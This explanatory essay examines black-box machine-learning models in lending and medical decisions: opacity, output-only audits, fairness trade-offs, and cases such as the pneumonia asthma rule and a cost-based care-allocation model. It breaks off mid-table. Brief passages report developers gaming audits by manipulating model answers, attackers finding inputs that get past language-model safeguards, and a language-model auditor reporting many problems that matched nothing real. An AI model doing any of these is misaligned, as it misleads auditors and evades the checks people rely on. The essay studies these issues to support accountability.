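# Why black-box machine learning models are a problem in medical treatment, credit scoring and other ethically sensitive decisions

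## What a black-box model is, and the argument against deciding with one

A black-box model is a computer model that people cannot follow from input to output, because it is too complex, because its owner keeps it secret, or both. Lenders use such models to estimate which applicants will repay, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients need treatment. Critics object that without knowing how a model reached its estimate, nobody can properly check a decision based on it or justify that decision to the person affected. Both senses of the term are standard. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies it to any function that is proprietary or too complicated for a human to comprehend, and Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, define it in nearly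 the same way.

### How a model learns from past cases

In machine learning, a person collects past cases and a training program searches for a rule that fits them, instead of the person writing the rule as in ordinary programming. Each case has inputs, which are the facts available at the time of the decision, and a label, which is the later outcome the model is supposed to predict.

In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) work through a lending example using Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. Ten inputs describe each borrower, among them age, income, number of open loans, past late payments, and credit utilisation (the share of a credit limit the borrower has drawn). The label records whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years.

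A model turns inputs into an output using parameters, numbers that a training program adjusts to get the best result on some measure of success. Someone has to choose that measure. Chi and Birbil chose net benefit, which raises a model's score for every future defaulter it flags and applies a penalty for every sound borrower it flags by mistake. The size of the penalty depends on how much risk a lender will tolerate. For a lender who accepts a risk of up to 10%, it is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, of the gain from flagging a defaulter, so nine false alarms cancel out one defaulter caught. For a lender who accepts up to 50%, a single false alarm does. The model therefore contains a judgment about whose mistakes matter, and how much, before it scores anyone.

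After training, the parameters stay fixed. The model then scores new applicants, whose labels nobody can know yet, on the assumption that they will behave like past borrowers with similar inputs. Its output is only a number, which the lender turns into a decision by setting a cutoff.

### A model that anyone can add up

Chi and Birbil's training produced a points scorecard, which kept five inputs and dropped the rest:

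| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 1 for each 10% of the limit in use, up to 15 |
| Any past late payment (30 days or more) | 9 |
| Eight or more open credit lines and loans | 1 |
| At least one real estate loan | −1 |
| Age 52 or over | −2 |

The corresponding risk of serious delinquency is 2.8% for a total of 9 points or less, 14.0% for 10 to 14 points, 26.8% for 15 to 17 points, and so on up to 90.0% for 25 points or more. A lender with a 10% cutoff would flag anyone who scores 10 or above.

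Models of this kind share a form:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here b is a starting value (zero on this card), x₁ is the applicant's value for the first input, and f₁ is the rule that converts that value into points. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) uses the same form for scores that people can compute by hand. A model with this form is called an additive model, and each input's contribution does not depend on any other input.

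An applicant with three open accounts and no mortgage gets no points from those two lines of the card, so her score depends on the other three inputs. She is 45, uses 60% of her credit limit and has never paid late. Her score is 0 + 6 + 0 + 0 = 6, her predicted risk is 2.8%, and she passes. With one late payment, her score would be 15 and her risk 26.8%, and the lender would flag her. If she were 55 with the same late payment, she would have 13 points and still be flagged. She can also see from the card what would help. At 45 with a late payment, she would have to bring her utilisation below 5%, where it rounds to zero, to lower her score to 9.

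Chi and Birbil offer the card as an illustration, not a finished lending tool. But anyone can do these sums by hand, and anyone who thinks a borrower's age should not affect a loan decision can point to the line that uses it.

### Boosted trees, neural networks and language models

Statistical credit scoring goes back to 1941, and for most of its history the models looked something like that card. That changed in the 2010s, when fast programs for building boosted trees appeared. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) lists one of them, XGBoost, among the best-performing black-box models for credit scoring.

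A decision tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. Boosting means building one tree, measuring its errors, building a second tree to correct them, and repeating this, often for hundreds of rounds. The final score is the sum of the numbers from all the trees.

A boosted model's score is also a sum, but each tree in it can use several inputs, whereas each term on the scorecard depends on only one. Suppose a lender adds one such tree to the card above, with six extra points if the applicant has paid late before and also uses more than half of her limit. Going from 40% to 60% utilisation then changes the score by two points for someone who has never paid late and by eight for someone who has. The effect of utilisation now depends on the rest of the applicant's file. One extra rule like this is easy to read, but several hundred overlapping rules are not. *Interpretable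 hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) notes that, as a result, there is no scorecard-style table to give a regulator.

Lenders put up with this because the interactions can be real. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, point out that a conventional scorecard gives 85% utilisation the same value in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent ones. Boosted trees can treat the two borrowers differently. (If every tree asks only one question, the whole thing collapses back into an additive model, which is how *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* arrives at its point systems. Boosting as such does not make a black box.)

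A neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs, passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, feeds the results into another layer of weighted sums, and repeats this until the last layer gives the output. The weights are the model's parameters. A person could check the arithmetic in each step, but the numbers in the middle don't stand for anything that anyone chose in advance, and each input affects the output along many paths at once. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that even someone with all the right training can fail to follow a model like this, because it has too many connections and weights for a person to go through.

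Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the largest neural networks. Current ones have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026). They are also trained differently. A bank that trains boosted trees on its own loan records at least knows what data the model learned from. A language model first learns from a huge mass of general data, usually at another company, and is only later adapted to judge loan files or patient notes. For this reason, *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) puts general-purpose models in a separate class from black boxes trained for one task. It also treats readability as a matter of degree, which seems right, since five lines of points are clearly readable and a billion weights clearly are not, but twenty short trees are harder to classify.

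### Where opacity comes from, and what disclosure would cure

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three sources of opacity, and most later writing on the subject starts from them. As *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) summarizes them, an institution may conceal the system on purpose, the people looking at it may lack the training to read code, or the system may work in a way that human reasoning cannot follow at its scale. Burrell separated the three because they call for different remedies, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) stresses.

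A lender can turn any model into a black box by keeping it secret, even the five-line card above. Pedreschi and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 US credit records in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least fifty points between the three big credit bureaus. Either the bureaus' formulas have different biases or they are highly arbitrary, and an outsider can't tell which. Disclosing the formulas would eliminate this kind of opacity.

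Companies object to disclosure mainly on the grounds that the formula is a trade secret and that applicants would game a formula they could see. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that both worries are sometimes genuine but think firms also use them as excuses. A trade secret normally lasts only until competitors work it out from the product. A decision model gives them no product to take apart, and its decisions are scattered among thousands of people who each see only their own, so the secret can last far longer than the investment behind it would warrant. A vendor that builds a model to order for a public agency has also already been paid for the work. Cofone and Strandburg insist, too, that disclosure can be partial, since a firm can publish its error rates for different groups without giving its formula to a rival.

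A lack of technical training can also keep people from understanding a model. Publishing a credit model's code does not help an applicant who cannot read code unless a specialist reads it for her or the lender has to describe the model in plain language. She needs both disclosure and someone to explain the model.

Opacity is hard to remedy when it comes from a model's complexity. *Data over dialogue* (2025), which applies Burrell's scheme to medicine, quotes her description of a "mismatch" between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. Even if a company published every weight of a neural network, the public could not follow how it reached a decision, and neither could the people who built it. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this problem is overstated, because a firm can still reveal what it trained the model to achieve and on what data, and outsiders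 can do a lot with that information. They add that complexity is partly a choice, since the decision-maker picks the type of model. A firm that wants to avoid scrutiny can therefore buy a model that nobody can interpret.

### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

The word "explanation" is used for two different things. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read how each input changes the output. The scorecard is an example, and the calculation itself explains the applicant's 15 points. An after-the-fact explanation is one that a second method computes after a black-box model has produced its output.

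Pedreschi and colleagues describe how LIME, a common method for explaining a black box's decisions, works. It takes a refused applicant's record and generates many slightly altered copies, with a bit more income or one fewer late payment. It runs every copy through the black box and fits a small, readable model to the outputs. That model might indicate that, for records close to this applicant's, high credit utilisation was the main factor pushing towards refusal. This describes how the black box behaves near one record, but the black box itself remains unreadable.

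An explanation of a black-box model must be wrong somewhere. Rudin observes that if it matched the black box everywhere, it would itself be an interpretable model, and the lender could use it instead of the original. An explanation can also reproduce the black box's outputs using different factors. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the available data, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions by using race. A defendant would then get an explanation based on race, which the original model never used. This is part of why Rudin wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

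### The argument

A decision is ethically sensitive here when the stakes are serious, the person affected has a claim to fair treatment, and errors are hard to notice or undo. A streaming service's film suggestion is not such a decision, and nobody needs an explanation for it. High stakes alone are not enough. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where a mistake can be costly, but a cable, unlike a loan applicant, has no claim to fair treatment.

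The condition about errors is easy to overlook. Sudjianto and Burakov note that lenders usually see repayment only for the loans they grant. If a model wrongly refuses a borrower who would have repaid, there is no record of the mistake. Similarly, if a model ranks a patient too low for treatment and she gets worse, her decline can look like the ordinary course of the disease.

For decisions like these, the argument against black-box models runs as follows:

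1. Such decisions must be checkable for error and unfairness.
2. They must be justifiable to the person affected.
3. Both checking and justifying require an understanding of how the model reached the decision.
4. No one has that understanding of a black-box model.

Therefore a black-box model should not make these decisions.

Premise 1 is a demand for audits. An audit is a check, by someone able to report faults, of whether a model's decisions meet stated standards of accuracy, fairness or law. In the terms of *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), people want an audit to give them grounds to believe that a decision is fair, that it followed the community's rules and that the model is reliable. Reliability is harder to establish than a good test score might suggest. Pedreschi and colleagues describe an image classifier that was meant to tell wolves from huskies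 but called an animal a wolf when there was snow behind it. Such a model can score very well if the test photos show only wolves in snow, yet it would mistake a husky in snow for a wolf.

Premise 2 concerns what an institution owes the person it makes a decision about. Besold and Uckelman imagine a bank that tells a refused applicant that the algorithm returned a "no". This is true, and may even be the cause of the refusal, but it explains almost nothing to the applicant. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues in political terms that even a system's accurate results will look arbitrary to people who cannot tell why it acted. On this view, a bank wrongs an applicant when no one can explain the refusal, even if the refusal is correct.

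Premise 3 connects these demands to the facts about models, and much depends on what "understanding" means. Besold and Uckelman distinguish explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it produced a particular result. An auditor mainly wants the first kind of explanation, while a refused applicant mainly wants the second. The premise also implies that no amount of testing a model's outputs would be a sufficient check.

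In premise 4, "no one" includes the model's builders. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that machine learning is typically opaque even to experts, who will not know how the system found a pattern or even what the pattern is. The premise fits models that are too complex to read, but not a secret scorecard, which somebody at the company understands. For secret models, the premise has to be narrowed to cover only people in a position to check the decision independently.

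The argument usually comes with a further claim, that a model trained on past human decisions can pick up the prejudices in them. Pedreschi and colleagues warn that these prejudices may then become general rules hidden deep in the model. If no one can follow how the model gets from input to output, a bias against women could be part of that process for years without anyone noticing.

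## What an audit can establish without understanding the model

Auditors check black-box models' decisions without understanding how the models reached them, contrary to the third premise of the argument. They usually do this through an output-only audit. The auditor feeds the model inputs, or collects decisions it has already made, and studies the outputs without seeing the parameters or the code. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this level of access as the minimum for an informative audit. A program is easy to query repeatedly, and it gives an auditor the same answers it would give in use.

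### Choosing a standard and counting cases

An auditor checking whether a credit model is fair to women has to decide what counts as fair. She could compare approval rates, which requires only the decisions and the applicants' sex. Or she could compare error rates, which are the share of each sex the model refused among people who would have repaid, and the share it approved among those who would have defaulted. Error rates require the true outcomes, and nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. *P2NIA* (2025), a proposal for auditing black-box models, calls access to the true outcomes a strong assumption.

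She could also check whether the model is calibrated for men and women separately. It is calibrated if, within each group, about 10% of the applicants given a 10% risk of default do default, and likewise for every other score. Error rates and calibration both depend on the recorded outcome, which may measure the wrong thing, as it did in a US hospital programme that used patients' costs as a stand-in for their illness.

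Approval rates are the easiest of these figures to get but the hardest to interpret. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) points out that a gap between groups may simply reflect differences in creditworthiness. In US law, a disparate impact case starts with such a gap. Once an applicant has tied a statistically significant gap to a particular practice, the lender must justify the practice, and courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification.

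Suppose the auditor starts with approval rates anyway, and draws 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants at random. The model approves 60% of the men and 56% of the women. The gap is four percentage points, but a different random sample would have given a somewhat different gap. Its standard error is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about −0.3 to 8.3 points. The model may refuse women far more often than men, or it may very slightly favour them. With only 50 applicants in each group the margin would be about 19 points either way, and the auditor would have learned next to nothing. To get the margin down to two points she would need about 4,700 in each group.

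An auditor who can query the model freely can easily get enough cases. If she has to rely on past decisions at a small hospital, she may never have enough. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a way to use fewer queries by sending the model cases in batches and updating the estimate after each batch. The calculation doesn't depend on what goes on inside the model, so it would be the same for a five-line scorecard, a neural network or a loan officer.

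### Why no model can pass every fairness test

It would be natural to demand that a model satisfy all of these standards at once. In general it can't. Take a model that gives every applicant one of two scores, high risk or low risk, and a lender that refuses everyone with a high score. The numbers here are invented:

| | 1,000 men | 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Would default, in all | 250 (25%) | 160 (16%) |
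| High risk, refused | 500, of whom 200 would default (40%) | 200, of whom 80 would default (40%) |
| Low risk, approved | 500, of whom 50 would default (10%) | 800, of whom 80 would default (10%) |
| Sound borrowers refused | 300 of 750 (40%) | 120 of 840 (14%) |
| Defaulters approved | 50 of 250 (20%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated, because men and women with the same score carry the same risk. Yet the lender is nearly three times as likely to refuse a man who would have repaid as a woman who would have. The man could reasonably call that unfair, and the lender could just as reasonably reply that it treated people with the same risk alike.

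The trouble comes from the base rates, the 25% and 16% who would default. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives the formula that ties the figures together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the share of sound borrowers the model flags, p is the base rate, PPV is the share of flagged people who would default, and FNR is the share of defaulters the model misses. For the men this gives 1/3 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and for the women 0.19 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.14. If PPV is the same for both sexes but p differs, FPR and FNR cannot both be the same.

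The lender could try to equalize the error rates by also refusing 30% of the low-risk women, picked at random. It would then turn away 40% of the women who would repay, the same as for men, but it would still approve 35% of the women who would default, compared with 20% of the men who would. It would also have refused 240 low-risk women solely to improve the figures in the table.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves the general result that a score can be calibrated in both groups and balanced in its errors only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Coming close to meeting all of these standards requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Kleinberg and his colleagues had in mind the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict rearrest. Critics showed that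 it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones, and defenders correctly replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. The base rates differed in the disputed data, where 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested.

The proof applies to any scores, including those that people assign. Showing that a black-box model fails one of these tests therefore does not show that its opacity did any harm, because a model that anyone can read would also have failed at least one of them. The auditor has to say which standard matters for the decision at hand, and understanding the model better will not settle that.

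### Cases nobody tried

Averages aside, an auditor with query access can run a simple experiment. She takes the record of a refused applicant, changes one input, and runs it again. If the decision changes, that input mattered for that applicant. (She can't do this with sex if the model is not given it, though other inputs may act as proxies.)

An auditor's findings about one applicant may not apply to the next. In the modified scorecard described earlier, higher credit utilisation lowered the score far more for someone who had paid late before. An auditor who tested utilisation only on applicants with clean records would report a small effect and miss the greater harm to those who had paid late.

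To be safe, she would have to test combinations of inputs. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have 1,048,576 possible combinations, so her sample of 2,000 applicants covers at most 0.2% of them. A computer could test a million if the company allowed that many queries, but forty yes-or-no inputs have more than a trillion, and real loan files also contain amounts and dates. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) state in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions about it.

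An auditor can use a random sample to estimate how the model behaves on average for people like the ones she sampled, but random sampling is a poor way to find rare faults. If a model goes badly wrong for one applicant in 10,000, a random sample of 2,000 will include no such applicant about 82% of the time. When it includes one, she will see a single bad prediction among many ordinary ones.

### A trial with planted faults

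Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how much this matters in practice, using models whose faults they knew. They trained eight models on the records of a large international stroke trial. Each model used 25 facts about a patient to predict either death within six months or the combined outcome of death or dependency at six months. They then made 24 altered copies, each with one fault. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of an established risk factor, and some predicted a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke.

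The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, which could only send the models made-up patients and analyse the predictions. Nobody told it which models had faults. It audited each altered model three times and found the fault in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversal. A short script that Liu and Yang wrote for comparison found all 24 faults, but they wrote it knowing exactly what kinds of fault to look for.

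That is an impressive result for output-only auditing, but it has large qualifications. The faults were big, and the instructions named the three kinds of problem. The smallest affected subgroup was 6% of patients, far more than one in 10,000. The language model also reported a great many problems, and of the 1,089 that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of those described something real but very small, while 15% of the checkable reports matched nothing Liu and Yang could find. The language model listed more problems for the clean models than for the faulty ones. A hospital would need a person or program to check each item on the list by querying the audited model again.

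For each model, this auditor wrote a formula that closely reproduced the predictions, accounting for about 98% of their variation on average. One might object that the auditor therefore did understand the models. The typical formula had 128 terms, so no clinician could take it in at a glance. But even if having such a formula counts as understanding, the auditor got it by testing the models, whereas under premise 3 an auditor must understand a model before she can check anything.

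### From a gap to its cause

Sometimes an auditor cannot query the model and has only a file of old scores. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presents an early method for this situation and tests it on LendingClub, an online lender. The data covered loans made from 2007 to 2011 and included the details of each loan, LendingClub's risk score and whether the borrower repaid. On these loans, the researchers trained two readable additive models (with some extra terms for pairs of inputs), one to imitate LendingClub's score and the other to predict actual default. Because both models were additive, Tan and colleagues could subtract one from the other, input by input, and see where the score departed from what borrowers did.

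In the model of actual defaults, having a mortgage raised a borrower's risk more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime crisis, than it did later. The change was much weaker in the model that imitated LendingClub's score, perhaps because the lender was slow to update its scoring as conditions changed. An audit can become outdated in the same way, because an auditor who approved a credit model after testing it on borrowers from 2005 would have had no evidence about borrowers in 2008.

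The method needs a good imitation, so Tan and colleagues checked how closely theirs matched the original scores. The imitation exactly recovered the weights of 3, 1 and 1 in a simple police score whose formula they knew. Its typical error for LendingClub was about 2.5 on a scale from 2 to 36, and a much more complicated imitation hardly did better. They also looked for signs that the lender had used important information missing from the file. If it had, the imitation and the default model should tend to make errors on the same loans. They found this pattern for COMPAS but not for LendingClub.

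Even so, the audit could not establish for certain why the score and the outcomes differed. There may have been too few cases of some kind, the original model may have been too simple to capture a pattern, or its makers may have kept it simple on purpose. Each difference between the two models needed further investigation.

Coots and colleagues faced the same problem with much better data. They used 79,251 loans from 2019 to audit a US online platform that approves and prices personal loans with no human involved. They did not rely on default rates, because these can differ between groups even when a lender makes no mistakes. For example, if a lender accepts everyone whose risk of default is below 10%, and a larger share of the accepted men than of the accepted women are just below that limit, the men will default more often.

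They compared profits instead. A lender that judges risk correctly and charges accordingly should earn about the same from each group. The platform earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men, which suggests that women were paying more than their risk justified.

Two innocent explanations don't appear to account for the gap. Lenders often want a higher return on riskier loans, but the men were the riskier group, so that should have pushed the gap the other way. Men may also shop around more and accept only good offers, but the gap remained when Coots and colleagues estimated what would have happened if everyone had taken the first loan they asked for.

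That left the risk model, whose scores the platform withheld. The researchers therefore trained a substitute on the same inputs, and it slightly overestimated women's risk. As a check, they compared men and women paying the same interest rate. The women defaulted less often, so the platform's own model probably made the same mistake.

This counts heavily against premise 3. Outsiders found a gender bias in a commercial black-box model without seeing the model. The platform gave them every input it used, which is unusual, but the profit comparison needs only repayment records and the borrowers' sex (which they had to guess from first names). They could not explain the bias. Coots and colleagues suggest, as one possibility among many, that the inputs a lender may lawfully use leave out something relevant, such as help from family in a bad month. Their test also covers only people who got loans,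 so a lender that turned away creditworthy women at random and priced the remaining loans correctly would pass it.

### What inside access adds

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than a model's outputs. They point out that, besides there being too many possible inputs to test, the results depend on which cases the auditor thinks to try. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its reasoning. Output tests also give a developer little idea of how to fix a fault, and the usual fix, more training on the cases that went wrong, can leave the cause in place. They want auditors to have access to the model's parameters and internal activity, as well as its training data and development records. An auditor who knows that the training examples came from an unrepresentative group of people, for instance, knows where to start looking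 for faults.

Most of Casper and colleagues' evidence is about language models and image classifiers. These accept any text or picture, and the concern is often that an attacker will find an unusual input that gets past a safeguard. Faults are easier to find in a loan model with twenty variables, because there are far fewer possible cases to test. Access to a model's internals also doesn't amount to understanding it. Casper and colleagues hope that studying internals will one day give auditors evidence that certain failures *cannot* happen, which testing can never provide, but they admit that nobody yet knows how to do this thoroughly for large models.

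*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how access to a model affects the accuracy of an audit. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with different gaps between two groups' average predictions. They then trained auditing programs to estimate each gap, varying how many queries a program could make and how much of the model's internals it could see. When the auditing program was large enough to use them, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Seeing the internals cut it by 1 to 3. This makes sense, since the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs and can be calculated from outputs alone. Companies can also game an audit by manipulating the model's answers, and Goyal and colleagues found that access to the internals was decisive for detecting this.

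Their models had only five inputs and learned from artificial data, so the exact figures won't carry over to a bank. But Liu and Yang found much the same on real patient data. Seeing the weights of two neural networks made the language model's description of them barely more accurate than it had been from queries alone. In their earlier study of simulated clinical networks, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), the language models audited just as well without the weights.

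So an auditor should ask for more cases and for outcomes to measure how large a gap is, but needs other kinds of inside access to find out why it exists, above all access to the training data and the records of how the company built the model. If the lending platform's model overestimated women's risk because of something about the borrowers that no input recorded, Coots and colleagues probably could not have found the reason by examining the model's weights.

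In practice, auditors' access depends mostly on what companies allow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which deals with the developers of the most advanced AI systems, finds that outsiders can often only query a system, and only at the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that results obtained this way depend heavily on the evaluator's technique. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Such control would seriously weaken an audit if it kept the auditor from reporting faults, however well she understood the model.

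### Testing a model and testing a person

The alternative to a model is usually a person, and people are hard to audit too. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) bases its reply to critics on this point. A manager accused of discriminating may lie about it, or may not know whether he did, since a large body of psychological research suggests that people often make up the reasons for their choices afterwards. A court can ask him whether he would have hired the same candidate had she been a man, but his answer is weak evidence. With a model, an auditor can change the candidate's sex in the file and run the model again, and can do the same for all applicants.

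The makers of a model also have to choose a specific outcome for it to predict, whereas a manager can say he wants "good workers" without defining the term. Suppose a firm trains its hiring model to predict punctual attendance, and women do worse on that measure. The firm may claim that it values attendance most. An auditor can check that claim against years of the firm's own performance reviews and promotions.

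Kleinberg and colleagues trace any discrimination by a model to people's choices of outcome, available inputs, training data and training procedure. Once those are fixed, they say, the model follows mechanically and cannot add bias of its own. An outside expert with the same data can train a rival model, and if the rival predicts much better, the firm was either careless or acting in bad faith. None of this requires anyone to follow the model from input to output. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that nobody can tell what such a model will do by reading its code, and that the way to find out is to run it.

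They go a little far in calling such experiments impossible with humans. Researchers have for years sent employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in the name. But an employer will consider only a few of these before getting suspicious, while a model can be tested on a million. A model's consistency also makes its bias more harmful, because it repeats the same mistake with every applicant in the country, while a prejudiced loan officer harms the customers of one branch. But that consistency is also why Coots and colleagues could learn so much from 79,251 loans, which all came from a single automated system. They would have learned far less about any one loan officer from the same number of loans made by hundreds of officers.

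The more serious limit is that the reply depends on inside access, so it doesn't support the use of a secret model with no records. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require firms to keep their training data and every component of the model, and to hand them over for inspection. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

Stored data would not solve every problem either. In one example, a man who feels threatened by very capable women hires only women who interviewed badly. The firm's records will then show women performing worse than men with similar applications. A model trained on those records will underrate women, and so will the outside expert's rival model, because neither has any data on the women he turned away.

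The claim that black-box models "cannot be audited" is therefore too strong. An auditor with enough cases, reliable outcomes and the freedom to report what she finds can measure how accurate a model is and how it treats large groups, and she has a good chance of catching a large fault of a kind she is looking for. Premise 3 has to be narrowed to the claims that testing alone cannot rule out serious errors for rare kinds of people or after conditions change, and that it often cannot reveal why a fault exists. These gaps may be tolerable for a bank that wants to know whether it overcharges women, but they are harder to accept for a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses, who may be the first such case the model has scored.

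## Faults found in models that decide who is treated

Researchers have documented serious faults in four medical models: one for pneumonia, one for allocating extra care, one for sepsis and one for liver transplants. Only the pneumonia model was certainly too complex for people to read. The sepsis model had a fairly simple formula that its maker kept secret, and the liver formula was public. The cases therefore test whether a fault can go unnoticed in a black-box model and whether a readable model would prevent this.

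### Asthma as a sign of low risk

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Each model estimated a patient's probability of dying. Hospitals would admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for people who are not very ill, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project.

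Neural networks were the most accurate models. Such models are usually compared by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset the networks reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model with one weight for each input. On a second dataset the networks led by only about 0.02.

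The project also tried a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors would expect the opposite. The rule fit the records because hospitals considered these patients so vulnerable that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. In a later talk, *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

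Suppose that 25% of asthmatic patients would die if they stayed at home, that intensive care cuts this to 5%, and that 11% of other patients die. The records contain only the 5% and the 11%, so a model trained on them would rank asthmatic patients among the safest without accounting for the intensive care that lowered their death rate. A hospital that followed the model would send them home, where 25% would die.

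Checking predictions against past outcomes would not expose this mistake, because the model predicts that few asthmatic patients will die, and in the records few did. An auditor who switched the asthma input on would see the predicted risk fall, but she would first have to think of testing asthma, and know enough medicine to recognise the danger. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers such a model good for a health insurer but thinks it needs repair before a hospital uses it to decide on treatment.

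The project team was sure that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining without asthmatic patients or removing the asthma input, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get unusually aggressive treatment, so a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that error by changing a single weight.

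Later work suggests they were right to worry. For their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset, which had 46 inputs for each of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. They trained an additive model with ten extra terms for pairs of inputs and graphed each term. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again and two others that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each appeared to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspected that, as with asthma, these patients had received earlier and more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the networks of the 1990s had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, but nobody knew because the rule-learning program had produced no rule about it.

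Making the model readable did not reduce accuracy here. On 4,352 patients held back for testing, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843, two methods that combine many decision trees had 0.846 and 0.849, and the additive model with pairs had 0.857.

This is the clearest support in medicine for the claim that a black-box model can hide a dangerous fault. But being able to read a model helps only if the reader can interpret what it shows. The age graph showed small jumps in risk at 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not say whether these came from retirement, from doctors treating very old patients differently, or from chance. The heart rate graph had an odd shape because no patient in the data had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Whoever entered the data had apparently recorded normal rates as zero.

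The 1990s team also learned of the networks' probable fault by reading a different model trained on similar records. A hospital could do the same today and still use the black box, but it would find only the patterns that the readable model had picked up. The 1990s team found the asthma pattern this way but missed the one involving chest pain.

### Cost in place of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial models to choose patients. By industry estimates, such models score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such model, among the most widely used, at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked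 doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records. At the cutoff for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so in effect a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get a place. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

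Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cutoff. To estimate the share without the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. In the simulation, the share rose to 46.5%.

The model did not use race. Its makers had trained it to predict what a patient's care would cost in the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance, and to mistrust and discrimination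 in the health system. If a hospital spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, an accurate prediction of cost will underestimate how ill the Black patients are.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label:

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% of scores |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
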